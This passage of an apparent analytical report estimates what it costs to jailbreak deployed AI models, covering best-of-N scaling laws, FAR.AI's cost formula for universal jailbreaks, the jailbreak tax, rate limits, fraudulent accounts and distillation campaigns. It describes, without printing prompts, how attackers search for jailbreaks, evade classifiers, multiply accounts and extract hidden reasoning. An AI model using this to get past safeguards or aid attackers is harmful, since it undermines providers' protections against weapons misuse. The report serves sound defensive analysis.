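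Evaluators would like to forecast from even fewer attempts, because testing costs them money too. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted success after 1,000 attempts from only 100 samples, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They assumed that the chance of success varies between requests following a Beta distribution, which again leads to a power law.

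The physicist Marco Biroli disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment* (2026). He borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a trapped particle escapes over a barrier after enough random kicks. Each forbidden request has an effective barrier *E*, and an attempt at it succeeds with probability *e^(−E)*. The barriers of different requests roughly follow a bell curve. For one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average barrier was 4.40 and the standard deviation 1.76. An attempt at a request with an average barrier therefore succeeds 1.2% of the time, so an attacker needs about 81 attempts. A request one standard deviation easier takes about 14 attempts, one standard deviation harder about 470, and two standard deviations harder over 2,700.

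After *N* attempts at every request, the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded is the average of *e^(−N·p)* over all requests, where *p = e^(−E)* is a request's chance of success per attempt and *E* is higher for harder requests. The attack tends to succeed on easy requests first, and the share does not fall as a power of *N* with a constant exponent. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share by only a fifth, while at 2 they reduce it a hundredfold. Biroli fitted this statistical model to runs of up to 100 attempts and used it to predict the share at up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and almost 2 for the method of Feng and colleagues.

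Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most runs varied the input in a way that requires the model's files. Biroli set the strength of the variation so that between 1% and 5% of attempts would work. The 81 attempts therefore illustrate how Biroli's model works but are a poor guide to what an attack on a commercial service would take. A human audit found that, on one model, only 14% of the answers the main grading program counted as successes were really harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter program. If six in seven successes are worthless to the attacker, the real cost per success is about seven times the apparent cost. The curve kept its shape under the stricter program, although the barriers were higher.

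Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), a group at Harvard, found a different result in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. With no attack or a weak one, the share of requests that have produced no unsafe response after *N* samples shrinks polynomially, as *N^(−ν)*. A strong attack adds an exponential factor, *e^(−μN)*. In their explanation, the decline is slow and polynomial when some requests are almost perfectly safe, because those requests remain safe through many attempts. It becomes exponential when the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of producing an unsafe response.

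Whether the share of unsuccessful requests falls exponentially or polynomially matters a lot to anyone with a large budget. Suppose half of all requests are still unsuccessful after 100 attempts each. If the decline is exponential, that share halves with every further 100 attempts, leaving only 0.1% after 1,000. If it is polynomial with *ν* = 0.5, 16% remain after 1,000. Halder and colleagues saw an exponential decline when they attacked a small Llama model, but for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the decline stayed polynomial even under attack.

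Biroli thinks the curve has an exponential part because the test contains a limited number of requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that one. Its chance of success per attempt is fixed, which makes the curve exponential. When Biroli took larger samples of requests, the curve became exponential later, as expected if this explanation is right. The explanation might also account for the contrast at Harvard, since a stronger attack would succeed on the hardest request sooner. Nobody seems to have tested it on a leading commercial model. Until someone does, an evaluator who has tried a few hundred requests a few hundred times each has little basis for a claim about a million attempts.

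The average over all requests hardly matters to an attacker who wants the answer to one particular question. They don't know in advance whether their request will take 14 attempts or 2,700.

### What a success rate at one attempt leaves out

Published success rates usually count an attack on a request as successful if any of several answers is harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the number of answers must then be reported with the rate, because generating more answers raises the rate without improving the attack. Attacks that use the same number of answers can still differ in cost, because some use additional models or produce much longer texts.

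The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, has some of the newest figures. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions so far in which people try to break AI models, and it uses the resulting attacks in its own tests. For each of 54 models, the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. The last two columns below are calculated from these chemical scores, assuming that attempts are independent.

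| Chemical misuse | 1 attempt (measured) | 10 attempts (calculated) | 100 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |

The calculated figures are probably too high for an attacker who repeats the same attacks, because some requests are harder than others. They may be too low for an attacker who learns from failures. At one attempt, Google's model looks four times as easy to break as OpenAI's, but after 100 attempts the two success rates differ by less than a third. The average number of attempts needed, about 18 for Google's model and 71 for OpenAI's, shows the fourfold difference regardless of how many attempts the attacker makes. This is a good reason to report the cost of a successful attack rather than a success rate.

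Attackers gain very little from most recent models by simply repeating a request. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, sent each of 180 technical requests ten times to four leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard*, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, seven of which concerned radiological or nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none. All four models refused every attempt at another 180 requests whose harmful purpose was more obvious. An attacker who wants more than this has to find or buy a jailbreak.

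### How the attacker's ability changes the odds

More and more attackers can use one AI model to persuade another to comply with a forbidden request. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. The study used four automated methods that imitate human attackers, with 50 forbidden requests and up to 25 attempts at each. It measured each model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

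An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve based on the gap between the attacker's and target's scores. Attackers did well when they were at least as capable as the target, but their success dropped quickly once the target was ahead. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, which suggests that heavy safety training can protect a model of modest ability. Attackers' scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than their scores in science and mathematics.

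Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less effective as models improve, but their forecast represents a human by an exam score of 89.8%, which is a crude measure of talent for manipulation. It seems more certain that better models will also help attackers. When a more capable open-weight model appears, anyone can use it to attack models already in service, and each attempt is more likely to succeed against the same target. Cost estimates therefore go out of date, and a provider that keeps an old model available should expect attacks on it to become cheaper.

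### From attempts to dollars

The *AI Security Leaderboard* goes further than most tests in pricing an attack. FAR.AI combined 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 candidates. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. It was looking for universal jailbreaks in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counted as universal in a field if it got relevant, usable and harmful answers to at least 75% of that field's 72 requests.

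The cost estimate is based on an attacker with a limited budget who tries many such candidates in random order. FAR.AI calculated the price of each attempt, *c*, from the amount of input and output text and the provider's rates. The attacker first screens a candidate on eight requests and discards it unless at least half of them work. The attacker then tests candidates that pass this screen on many more requests to check their reliability, and stops at the first one that passes.

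This confirmation takes 103 attempts. That is the smallest sample that gives the attacker at most a 5% risk of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose rate is 85%. The eight screening attempts count towards this total, so a candidate that survives screening needs 95 more. If a share *g* of candidates survives, the average candidate takes 8 + 95*g* attempts.

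The number of candidates the attacker has to go through depends on how common good ones are. If the pool holds *V* candidates and *W* of them can be expected to pass both tests, the attacker tries about *V/W*. FAR.AI then multiplies by a factor *R*, which is 1 if the successful candidates all differ and larger if they are near-duplicates of one another:

*cost of finding a universal jailbreak = c × (8 + 95g) × (V/W) × R*

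In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, each attempt costs five cents, 4% of candidates survive screening, and ten would pass both tests. The attacker goes through 100 candidates at an average of 11.8 attempts each, so the search costs $59. If the ten are so alike that *R* is 2, the estimate doubles to $118. Also with *R* at 2, an attacker who skipped the screening and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate tried would pay about $1,030.

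The adjustment for near-duplicates is debatable. FAR.AI reasons, correctly, that a model with ten variants of one weakness is less exposed than a model with ten separate weaknesses. But an attacker who draws at random from this pool will find a working jailbreak just as quickly whether the ten are similar or different. The adjustment makes more sense for attackers who assemble their own pool and might have missed the one idea that works.

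### What FAR.AI found

The costs below are for an attacker who screens first.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

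The ">" marks cases in which FAR.AI found no universal candidate, which doesn't prove that none exists. If three in every 1,000 candidates worked, a test of 1,000 would find none about 5% of the time. FAR.AI therefore calculates the cost as if about three candidates in its pool worked, and says with 95% confidence that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much. The actual cost could be far higher, or no amount of money might be enough. The figure is the same for all four models, including Grok, so it reflects how far FAR.AI searched and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

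FAR.AI also publishes a simpler figure, its spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is $58 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 jailbreaks). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, uses these averages when it reports that both models "broke for under $300". The averages are useful for estimating the costs of a seller who wants a stock of jailbreaks. The table is more useful for an attacker who needs only one, and every finite price it lists for Gemini is above $300.

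Skill saves an attacker much of this money. Of the 500 candidates that the experienced tester put together, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one field against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random candidates. The tester could expect the first or second candidate to work on Grok and the second or third on Gemini. None of the 500 was universal in any field against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

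Biology was the only field in which all four models resisted the attacks, probably because of filters outside the models themselves. When FAR.AI sent the biological requests without any jailbreak, all four services blocked at least 80% of them before the model could answer. When the tester chose the candidates, ten universal jailbreaks worked in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version, and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3, and sometimes worse. A provider can evidently raise the cost of a successful attack in one field while leaving it at about $100 in another.

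The dollar amounts depend a good deal on FAR.AI's assumptions. Without screening, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and to between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. Changing the settings never changed the order of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The grading programs missed about 24% of the answers that people judged harmful and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless ones. Real jailbreaks may therefore be somewhat more common, and cheaper to find, than the table shows.

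Other omissions make the table's figures too low. FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its software and its collection of components. It also counts only the price of queries, the first of the three parts of the cost per success described earlier, and leaves out accounts and penalties. Someone who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents should expect to lose some accounts, and if the provider bans quickly, queries may be the smallest part of the total cost.

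FAR.AI, however, left out automated attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they were too expensive to run on so many requests, though it notes that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Davies, whose team tests models together with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, reported in the undated talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tried, though with far more effort than before. A ">$14,200" in the table is compatible with that result, because it means that a cheap search with common components fails. It doesn't show how much a determined team of experts would need to spend.

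### Other ways to count the cost

Some researchers count computation instead of money. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure how many calculations an attack needs to succeed on half of all requests. They based this measure on the "work factor" in computer security, the effort it takes to break a system. They ran three kinds of attack on ten open models, with up to ten attempts per request.

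Counting the calculations an attack needs can distinguish between models with similar success rates. Within ten attempts, the attack that needed the least computation succeeded on 99%, 98% and 94% of requests for three sizes of the model Qwen2.5. To reach a 50% success rate, it needed 8 trillion calculations for the smallest model and 23 trillion for the largest. Some of that increase is because a larger model performs more calculations for every answer. When an attacker uses a commercial service, the provider does those calculations and sets its own price, so the count doesn't translate directly into the attacker's bill.

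Comparisons between versions of the same size avoid this problem. For Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published every stage of its training, the fewest calculations needed for an attack fell from 52 trillion after the first stage of training to follow instructions to 41 trillion after the second and 26 trillion after the last. Extra safety training for a Qwen3 model increased the computation two attacks needed, but a third attack, which had never reached 50% success against the ordinary version, did so against the one with extra training. The computation needed also differed up to fivefold between kinds of harm within a single model. A provider that tests one attack on one kind of harm could easily misjudge how hard its model is to break.

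Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that attackers can do the computationally intensive part of the search on their own model and then try the result on the target. This worked on about 15% of requests. Computation on the attacker's own machine uses electricity and takes time, but the target's provider never sees it and so can't ban anyone for it.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* counts calls to the target, because each one gives the provider another chance to notice. If an attack is allowed *N* calls after the first and uses *K* of them, the success counts for

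*1 − 0.2·(K/N)²*

The penalty depends on the share of its own budget that an attack uses, which makes different attacks hard to compare. In the published results, a method with a budget of 20 steps lost 20% of its score, while one with a budget of 250 lost about 15%. If the concern is detection, the attack that may make hundreds of calls should lose more. The factor of 0.2 is also a choice, not based on any measurement of how often providers notice attacks. Someone who knows the ban rate *d* can put it directly into the cost-per-success formula instead of using the discount.

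The number of calculations matters to attackers who run models themselves, the number of calls matters to a provider that monitors its service, and dollars are easiest to compare with what a successful attack is worth. None of these measures includes the attacker's working hours, which may be the largest expense for a person who searches for attacks by hand.

A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, could capture the cost of those hours, because people will take part only if they expect the reward to cover their trouble. Suppose a provider offers $10,000 for a universal jailbreak and someone claims it within a week. That person probably expected the search to cost them less than $10,000, so the reward gives a rough upper limit on the cost for people of their skill. If nobody claims it for a year, the cost may be higher, but the best searchers may also have been busy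 or have sold their jailbreak to someone else. Bounty hunters search with the provider's permission, so the price they accept doesn't include compensation for the risk of prosecution. Some also take part for the reputation and accept less than a criminal would.

### Finding a jailbreak once and using it many times

The price of a universal jailbreak has two parts, one for the search and one for each later use. Let *F* be the cost of finding it, *c* the cost of an attempt and *r* the share of later requests on which it works. If the attacker gets *m* useful answers out of it before it stops working, each costs on average

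*F/m + c/r*

If *F* is $14,200, the lowest figure compatible with FAR.AI's results for the strongest models, *r* is 75% and *c* is five cents, someone who needs ten answers pays $1,420 for each. The price per answer falls to about $14 for 1,000 answers and 21 cents for 100,000, which favours sellers over lone attackers. Banning accounts can raise *c*/*r*, the part of the price that a seller's customers pay again for each answer.

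Unlike a universal jailbreak, each successful input found by the repeated attack that Hughes and colleagues tested was tied to one request, so the next request needed a new search. Sending the same input again produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Such an attack costs little to begin but never becomes much cheaper, which may suit someone with a single question. Someone who wants help with a long project will do better with a universal jailbreak, even if it costs hundreds of dollars to find.

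A provider can lower *m* by blocking a jailbreak soon after people start to use it. FAR.AI adapted components from public sources partly because it expected providers to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. The underlying ideas often still worked in a new form. Blocking one version may therefore force an attacker to pay for another search, though one that costs less than the first.

The industry has begun to treat these properties separately. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a rating system modelled on the one security staff use for software flaws. It would rate a jailbreak by its scope, its ease of deployment and the capability an attacker gains from it. Scope affects how many answers an attacker can get from one jailbreak, ease of deployment affects what each answer costs,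 and capability gained affects what the answers are worth. A jailbreak could score high on all three and still have taken months of work to find, so a provider that wants to know how soon to expect the next one would also have to record how much work the search took.

### Whether a jailbroken model still does good work

All these prices are based on the assumption that the attacker gets something useful. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues introduced the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of quality in a jailbroken model's answers. If this loss were large, it would be some reassurance to providers, because attackers would be paying for answers that are often wrong.

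The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, has since fallen for the most capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, including people who had submitted them to Anthropic's bug bounty. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

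Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on questions of fact. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request also tended to reduce accuracy more. Some complicated jailbreaks got past Anthropic's classifiers between 52% and 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

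The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, avoided this trade-off. It is an automated search that draws many flags while it runs, but the jailbreaks it produced got past the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues tested evasion on 25 harmful requests, so the exact evasion rates are uncertain. They advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. The study covers the company's own products, so the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

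The tax adds little to the price of a single answer. In the example above, an answer cost 6.7 cents once the attacker had the jailbreak. A correct answer costs 7.2 cents if 7.7% of otherwise correct answers go wrong, and 10 cents if 33.1% do.

A jailbreak can reduce performance more on a long task, because errors accumulate. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all be right, and the jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each one right by 7.7%. The chance of completing the project falls to 45% of what it would have been. With a loss of 33.1% per step, it falls to 2%. The steps of a real project aren't independent, and a capable model may notice and correct its mistakes. But Zhu and colleagues did find a larger loss in a preliminary agentic test, where a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

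Wrong answers also cost some attackers more than others. An expert can spot one and ask again for a few cents, while a novice may discover the mistake only after buying the wrong materials or ruining an experiment. For the novices whom Anthropic's biological classifiers are meant to stop, such a mistake could cost more than the search for the jailbreak.

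## Limiting attempts and making accounts costly to replace

FAR.AI priced attacks on the assumption that attackers can make as many attempts as they can pay for. A provider can restrict attempts with a rate limit, a maximum number of requests in a given period. Whether the limit hinders an attacker depends largely on how easily they can open another account.

### How a rate limit works

Many online services limit requests with a token bucket, which works like a store of credits. (These tokens are unrelated to the fragments of words in which providers measure text.) For example, a bucket might hold up to 100 credits and refill at 1,000 a day.

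1. A new account starts with a full bucket of 100 credits.
2. The provider adds a credit about every 86 seconds, unless the bucket is full.
3. Each request uses up one credit.
4. When the bucket is empty, the provider refuses further requests or makes them wait.

If the bucket holds *B* credits and refills at a rate of *r*, the account can send at most *B + r·t* requests in a period *t*. With *B* = 100 and *r* = 1,000 per day, the limit is 1,100 requests on the first day and 10,100 in the first ten days. The bucket size allows short bursts, but the refill rate determines how much an account can do in the long run.

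A provider can also deduct credits according to the length of the text, keep a separate bucket for flagged requests, or limit how many new accounts it opens in a day. It then has to decide whose requests to count together.

| The provider counts per | To get around the limit, an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Account | Another e-mail address |
| Payment card | Another card number, perhaps stolen or virtual |
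| Person | Another person's identity documents |
| Organisation | Another organisation, perhaps one that exists only on a sign-up form |

Attackers already do most of this. The Alibaba-linked operators described earlier used disposable e-mail addresses and virtual cards, which are card numbers issued for online payments. One customer can have many such cards. The studio behind the fake dating apps had what Anthropic calls a fleet of throwaway organisations. Counting attempts per person is harder to evade, but it requires the provider to know who its customers are.

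### The comparison with password guessing

Websites have dealt with repeated guessing for much longer than AI providers have. *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) distinguishes between online and offline guessing. An online attacker enters guesses on the login page, where the site can slow them down or lock the account. An offline attacker has stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords and tests guesses on their own computers, where the site can't interfere. The paper estimates around a million guesses for an online attack and near 10^14, a hundred million times as many, for an offline one.

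A password of eight random lowercase letters has about 2 × 10^11 possibilities. An attacker with a million guesses has roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding it, while one with 10^14 guesses can try every possibility. Such a password can therefore be adequate only while the site limits the number of guesses.

Attacking a deployed model is like guessing passwords on a live website, because every attempt passes through the provider, which can limit attempts. (Nobody can limit attempts on an open-weight model.) But a limit protects a model less well than it protects a password. Someone breaking into a particular person's e-mail has to guess that person's password, so the site can count wrong guesses against that account, however many computers they come from. An attacker who wants a model's help can use many accounts to reach the same model, and the provider can't lock the model after ten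 bad requests without shutting out all its customers.

Attempts on models also succeed far more often. At Gray Swan's 1.4% success rate for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker needs about 71 attempts on average to succeed. Plenty of ordinary customers send that many requests in a day, so a limit low enough to stop this attacker would drive those customers away. Limits on the total number of requests are more useful against attackers who need many thousands.

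### When a limit gets in the way

One published attack needed about 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, a single account would take 660 days, but 66 accounts could finish the job in ten. In general, an attacker who needs *Q* queries within *T* days, with a limit of *L* per account per day, needs

*Q/(L·T)* accounts.

If accounts are free, this attacker can get around the limit just by opening 66 of them. If each account is a subscription that costs $20 a month, the 66 accounts cost $1,320. An attacker who can wait 30 days needs only 22 accounts and pays $440, so a limit of this kind mostly raises the price for attackers in a hurry.

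A query limit can do more when combined with bans, because it gives the provider time to react. Suppose the provider takes two days to notice and ban each account. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an account makes 2,000 queries before its ban, and the attacker uses up 330 accounts. With a limit of 100, the attacker uses up 3,300, even though the provider is no better or faster at spotting them.

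Many legitimate customers would find 100 queries a day too few. A provider can reduce this problem by starting new accounts on a low limit and raising it as they build a history of payments and normal use. If new accounts could send only 50 queries a day for their first month, an attacker who wanted to finish in ten days would need 1,320 of them, even if none were banned. The attacker could instead open accounts well in advance or steal established ones, but both cost more than opening a fresh account.

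### Counting only the suspicious requests

A login page usually limits wrong passwords but not correct logins. The nearest equivalent for a model is a limit on flagged requests. Suppose a provider suspends an account for the rest of the day after five flags, and its classifier flags half of an attacker's queries. The attacker then gets about ten queries per account per day instead of 1,000, and needs 6,600 accounts instead of 66 to finish in ten days.

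Suspending accounts after five flags in a day would rarely affect ordinary users. If the classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000, someone who sends 50 requests a day gets a false flag about every 20 days and will almost never get five in one day. But a company that sends 10,000 requests a day would get about ten false flags and be suspended around midday. The provider could instead limit large customers by the share of their requests it flags, say 1%. An attacker could then stay within the limit by sending 495 harmless queries for every five flagged ones, which costs money but isn't difficult.

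Limiting flagged requests is less reliable than limiting password guesses, because a website can check a password exactly, while a classifier can misjudge whether a request is forbidden. Requests the classifier misses don't count toward the limit, so the limit is most useful while an attacker is searching for a jailbreak, when many attempts fail and are flagged. It does little once the attacker has a jailbreak that the classifier doesn't detect.

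### Where attackers get accounts

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, so the company tightened its checks on all three.

Attackers can also buy access from a reseller. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that use their own accounts to pass on customers' requests, which hides the customers' identities from the provider. Some Chinese companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Because each subscription has a fixed price, the cost per query falls as more people share it. The agencies advise providers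 to compare an account's usage with its type of subscription, and to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately.

Resellers make it difficult to count attempts per person. Anthropic investigated one account that had been used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of those customers produced the application in about an hour. A limit on this account would have treated all of them as one person, and a ban would at most have made the applicant find another reseller.

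A third source is theft. A stolen API key comes with a paying owner and a history of legitimate use, so it can pass checks that a new account would fail. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Others in the extortion ring described earlier took AI keys from their victims' software suppliers. A provider can limit the damage by capping the spending on each key, but it also needs the key's owner to notice and report the theft.

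Account prices are harder to find than the number of accounts attackers use, but the way attackers use accounts gives a rough idea of what they pay. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI observed 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users over two days in July 2026, an average of four requests per user. If each account had cost $5, the operators would have spent $1.25 per request on accounts. They probably paid much less, though they may also have planned to use the accounts for longer than OpenAI let them.

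### The distillation campaigns

The best evidence of how attackers obtain accounts in bulk comes from covert distillation by rival developers. Distillers need millions of answers, so rate limits should hinder them more than any other attacker.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had run campaigns totalling over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI accounted for over 3.4 million and used several types of account, which made its requests harder to recognise as a single operation. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000. Its accounts sent requests at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load, and shared payment methods, so a limit per payment card might have caught some of them.

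Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers went through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

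The campaigns became much larger after that. Anthropic reported in September that the Alibaba-linked one peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Some of that campaign's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests several developers were buying access from the same suppliers.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, in total | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
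| Alibaba-linked, peak day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

A limit of 1,000 requests a day would hardly have affected any of them, unless a few accounts sent most of the requests. With a limit of 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts to sustain the Alibaba-linked peak. That is more than the 24,000 in all three February campaigns together, but someone willing to use two large proxy networks could obtain that many. No usable limit would have stopped the operators who sent OpenAI four requests per account.

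Raising the price of an account doesn't help much against distillation either if each account lasts a long time. At 860 requests a day, an account that survives for a month sends about 26,000 requests, so even a $200 account would add less than a cent to the price of each one. A jailbreaker who gets banned after every fifth attempt would pay $40 per attempt for the same accounts. To make distillation expensive, the provider has to shorten the life of the accounts or reduce what each request is worth.

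OpenAI has tried to shorten the life of these accounts. The number of suspicious users had grown to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. Johnson reports that OpenAI banned the accounts and strengthened its sign-up controls. OpenAI also attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, without publishing evidence. In November it announced a broader effort. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes thousands or tens of thousands in a week. Bans on this scale show that OpenAI can find fraudulent accounts in bulk and that somebody keeps supplying them.

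Some data reaches distillers through accounts that no sign-up check could identify as theirs. Anthropic found that proxy services often save their customers' conversations without telling them, and that developers buy the transcripts. Some developers also passed their own users' questions on to Claude without permission and kept the answers. In both cases ordinary users write the requests, so the distiller doesn't have to invent millions of them, and they look like ordinary use.

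### Making each account less useful

The model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers, is much of what distillers want. Anthropic and OpenAI normally show customers only a summary of it, so distillers look for ways to extract the full text. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

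That range comes from comparing how much reasoning text distillers extracted before and after the changes. In Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company says the amount fell by a factor of 10 to 100, or 90% to 99%. If distillers sent as many requests as before, each piece of reasoning now costs them 10 to 100 times as much, a far bigger increase than any plausible rate limit would achieve.

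Anthropic describes the evidence as early, and the figure may overstate how well the defences work because the company can count only the extraction it recognises. A distiller who finds a new method that Anthropic doesn't detect would drop out of the count. The figure also doesn't cover final answers and summaries, which distillers can still collect and train on.

To test how much this second-best material is worth, OpenAI trained copies of the same small model on either exact reasoning or summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks. The copies trained on exact reasoning did better, so hiding it reduces what a distiller gains but doesn't eliminate it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) also reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time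 against GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the average number of attempts per success from about two to 500. OpenAI chose the attacks itself, and real distillers may find better ones.

O'Shei objects that showing less of the reasoning also hurts honest customers, who pay for it. People who run autonomous agents use the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and with less of it to read, they may not stop the agent until it has done damage.

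### Identity checks and trusted access

An identity is harder to replace than an e-mail address. An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", requires customers to prove who they are before they get access. If every customer had exactly one verified account, a ban would be final, and the jailbreaker in the first invented example would have only a single account's 2.4% chance of success.

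Providers mostly use identity checks to decide who gets their riskiest capabilities, rather than requiring them of everyone. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they work in cyber defence (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (OpenAI, *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*).

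Individuals have to show a government identity document and pass a know-your-customer check. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, which makes it much harder to steal an account remotely. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members who don't comply keep their accounts but return to standard access. Organisations have to describe themselves and how they intend to use the models. OpenAI weighs this information against the risks and considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

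Approved customers get a model that refuses less. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they can turn on reduced refusals for a particular request. Under the contract for organisations, the customer must pay for third parties' claims if anyone uses its approved credentials in breach of the terms, and OpenAI removes the usual limits on the customer's liability for this. This gives customers a good reason to keep their credentials secure. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this liability are exempt.

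Anthropic has taken the simpler approach of not offering certain models to the general public. By September 2026 it had seen no attempts to distill two of these, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. By contrast, NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot AI extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, which is generally available. This comparison favours restricted access, although the public models were also much easier targets for anyone who just wanted many good answers.

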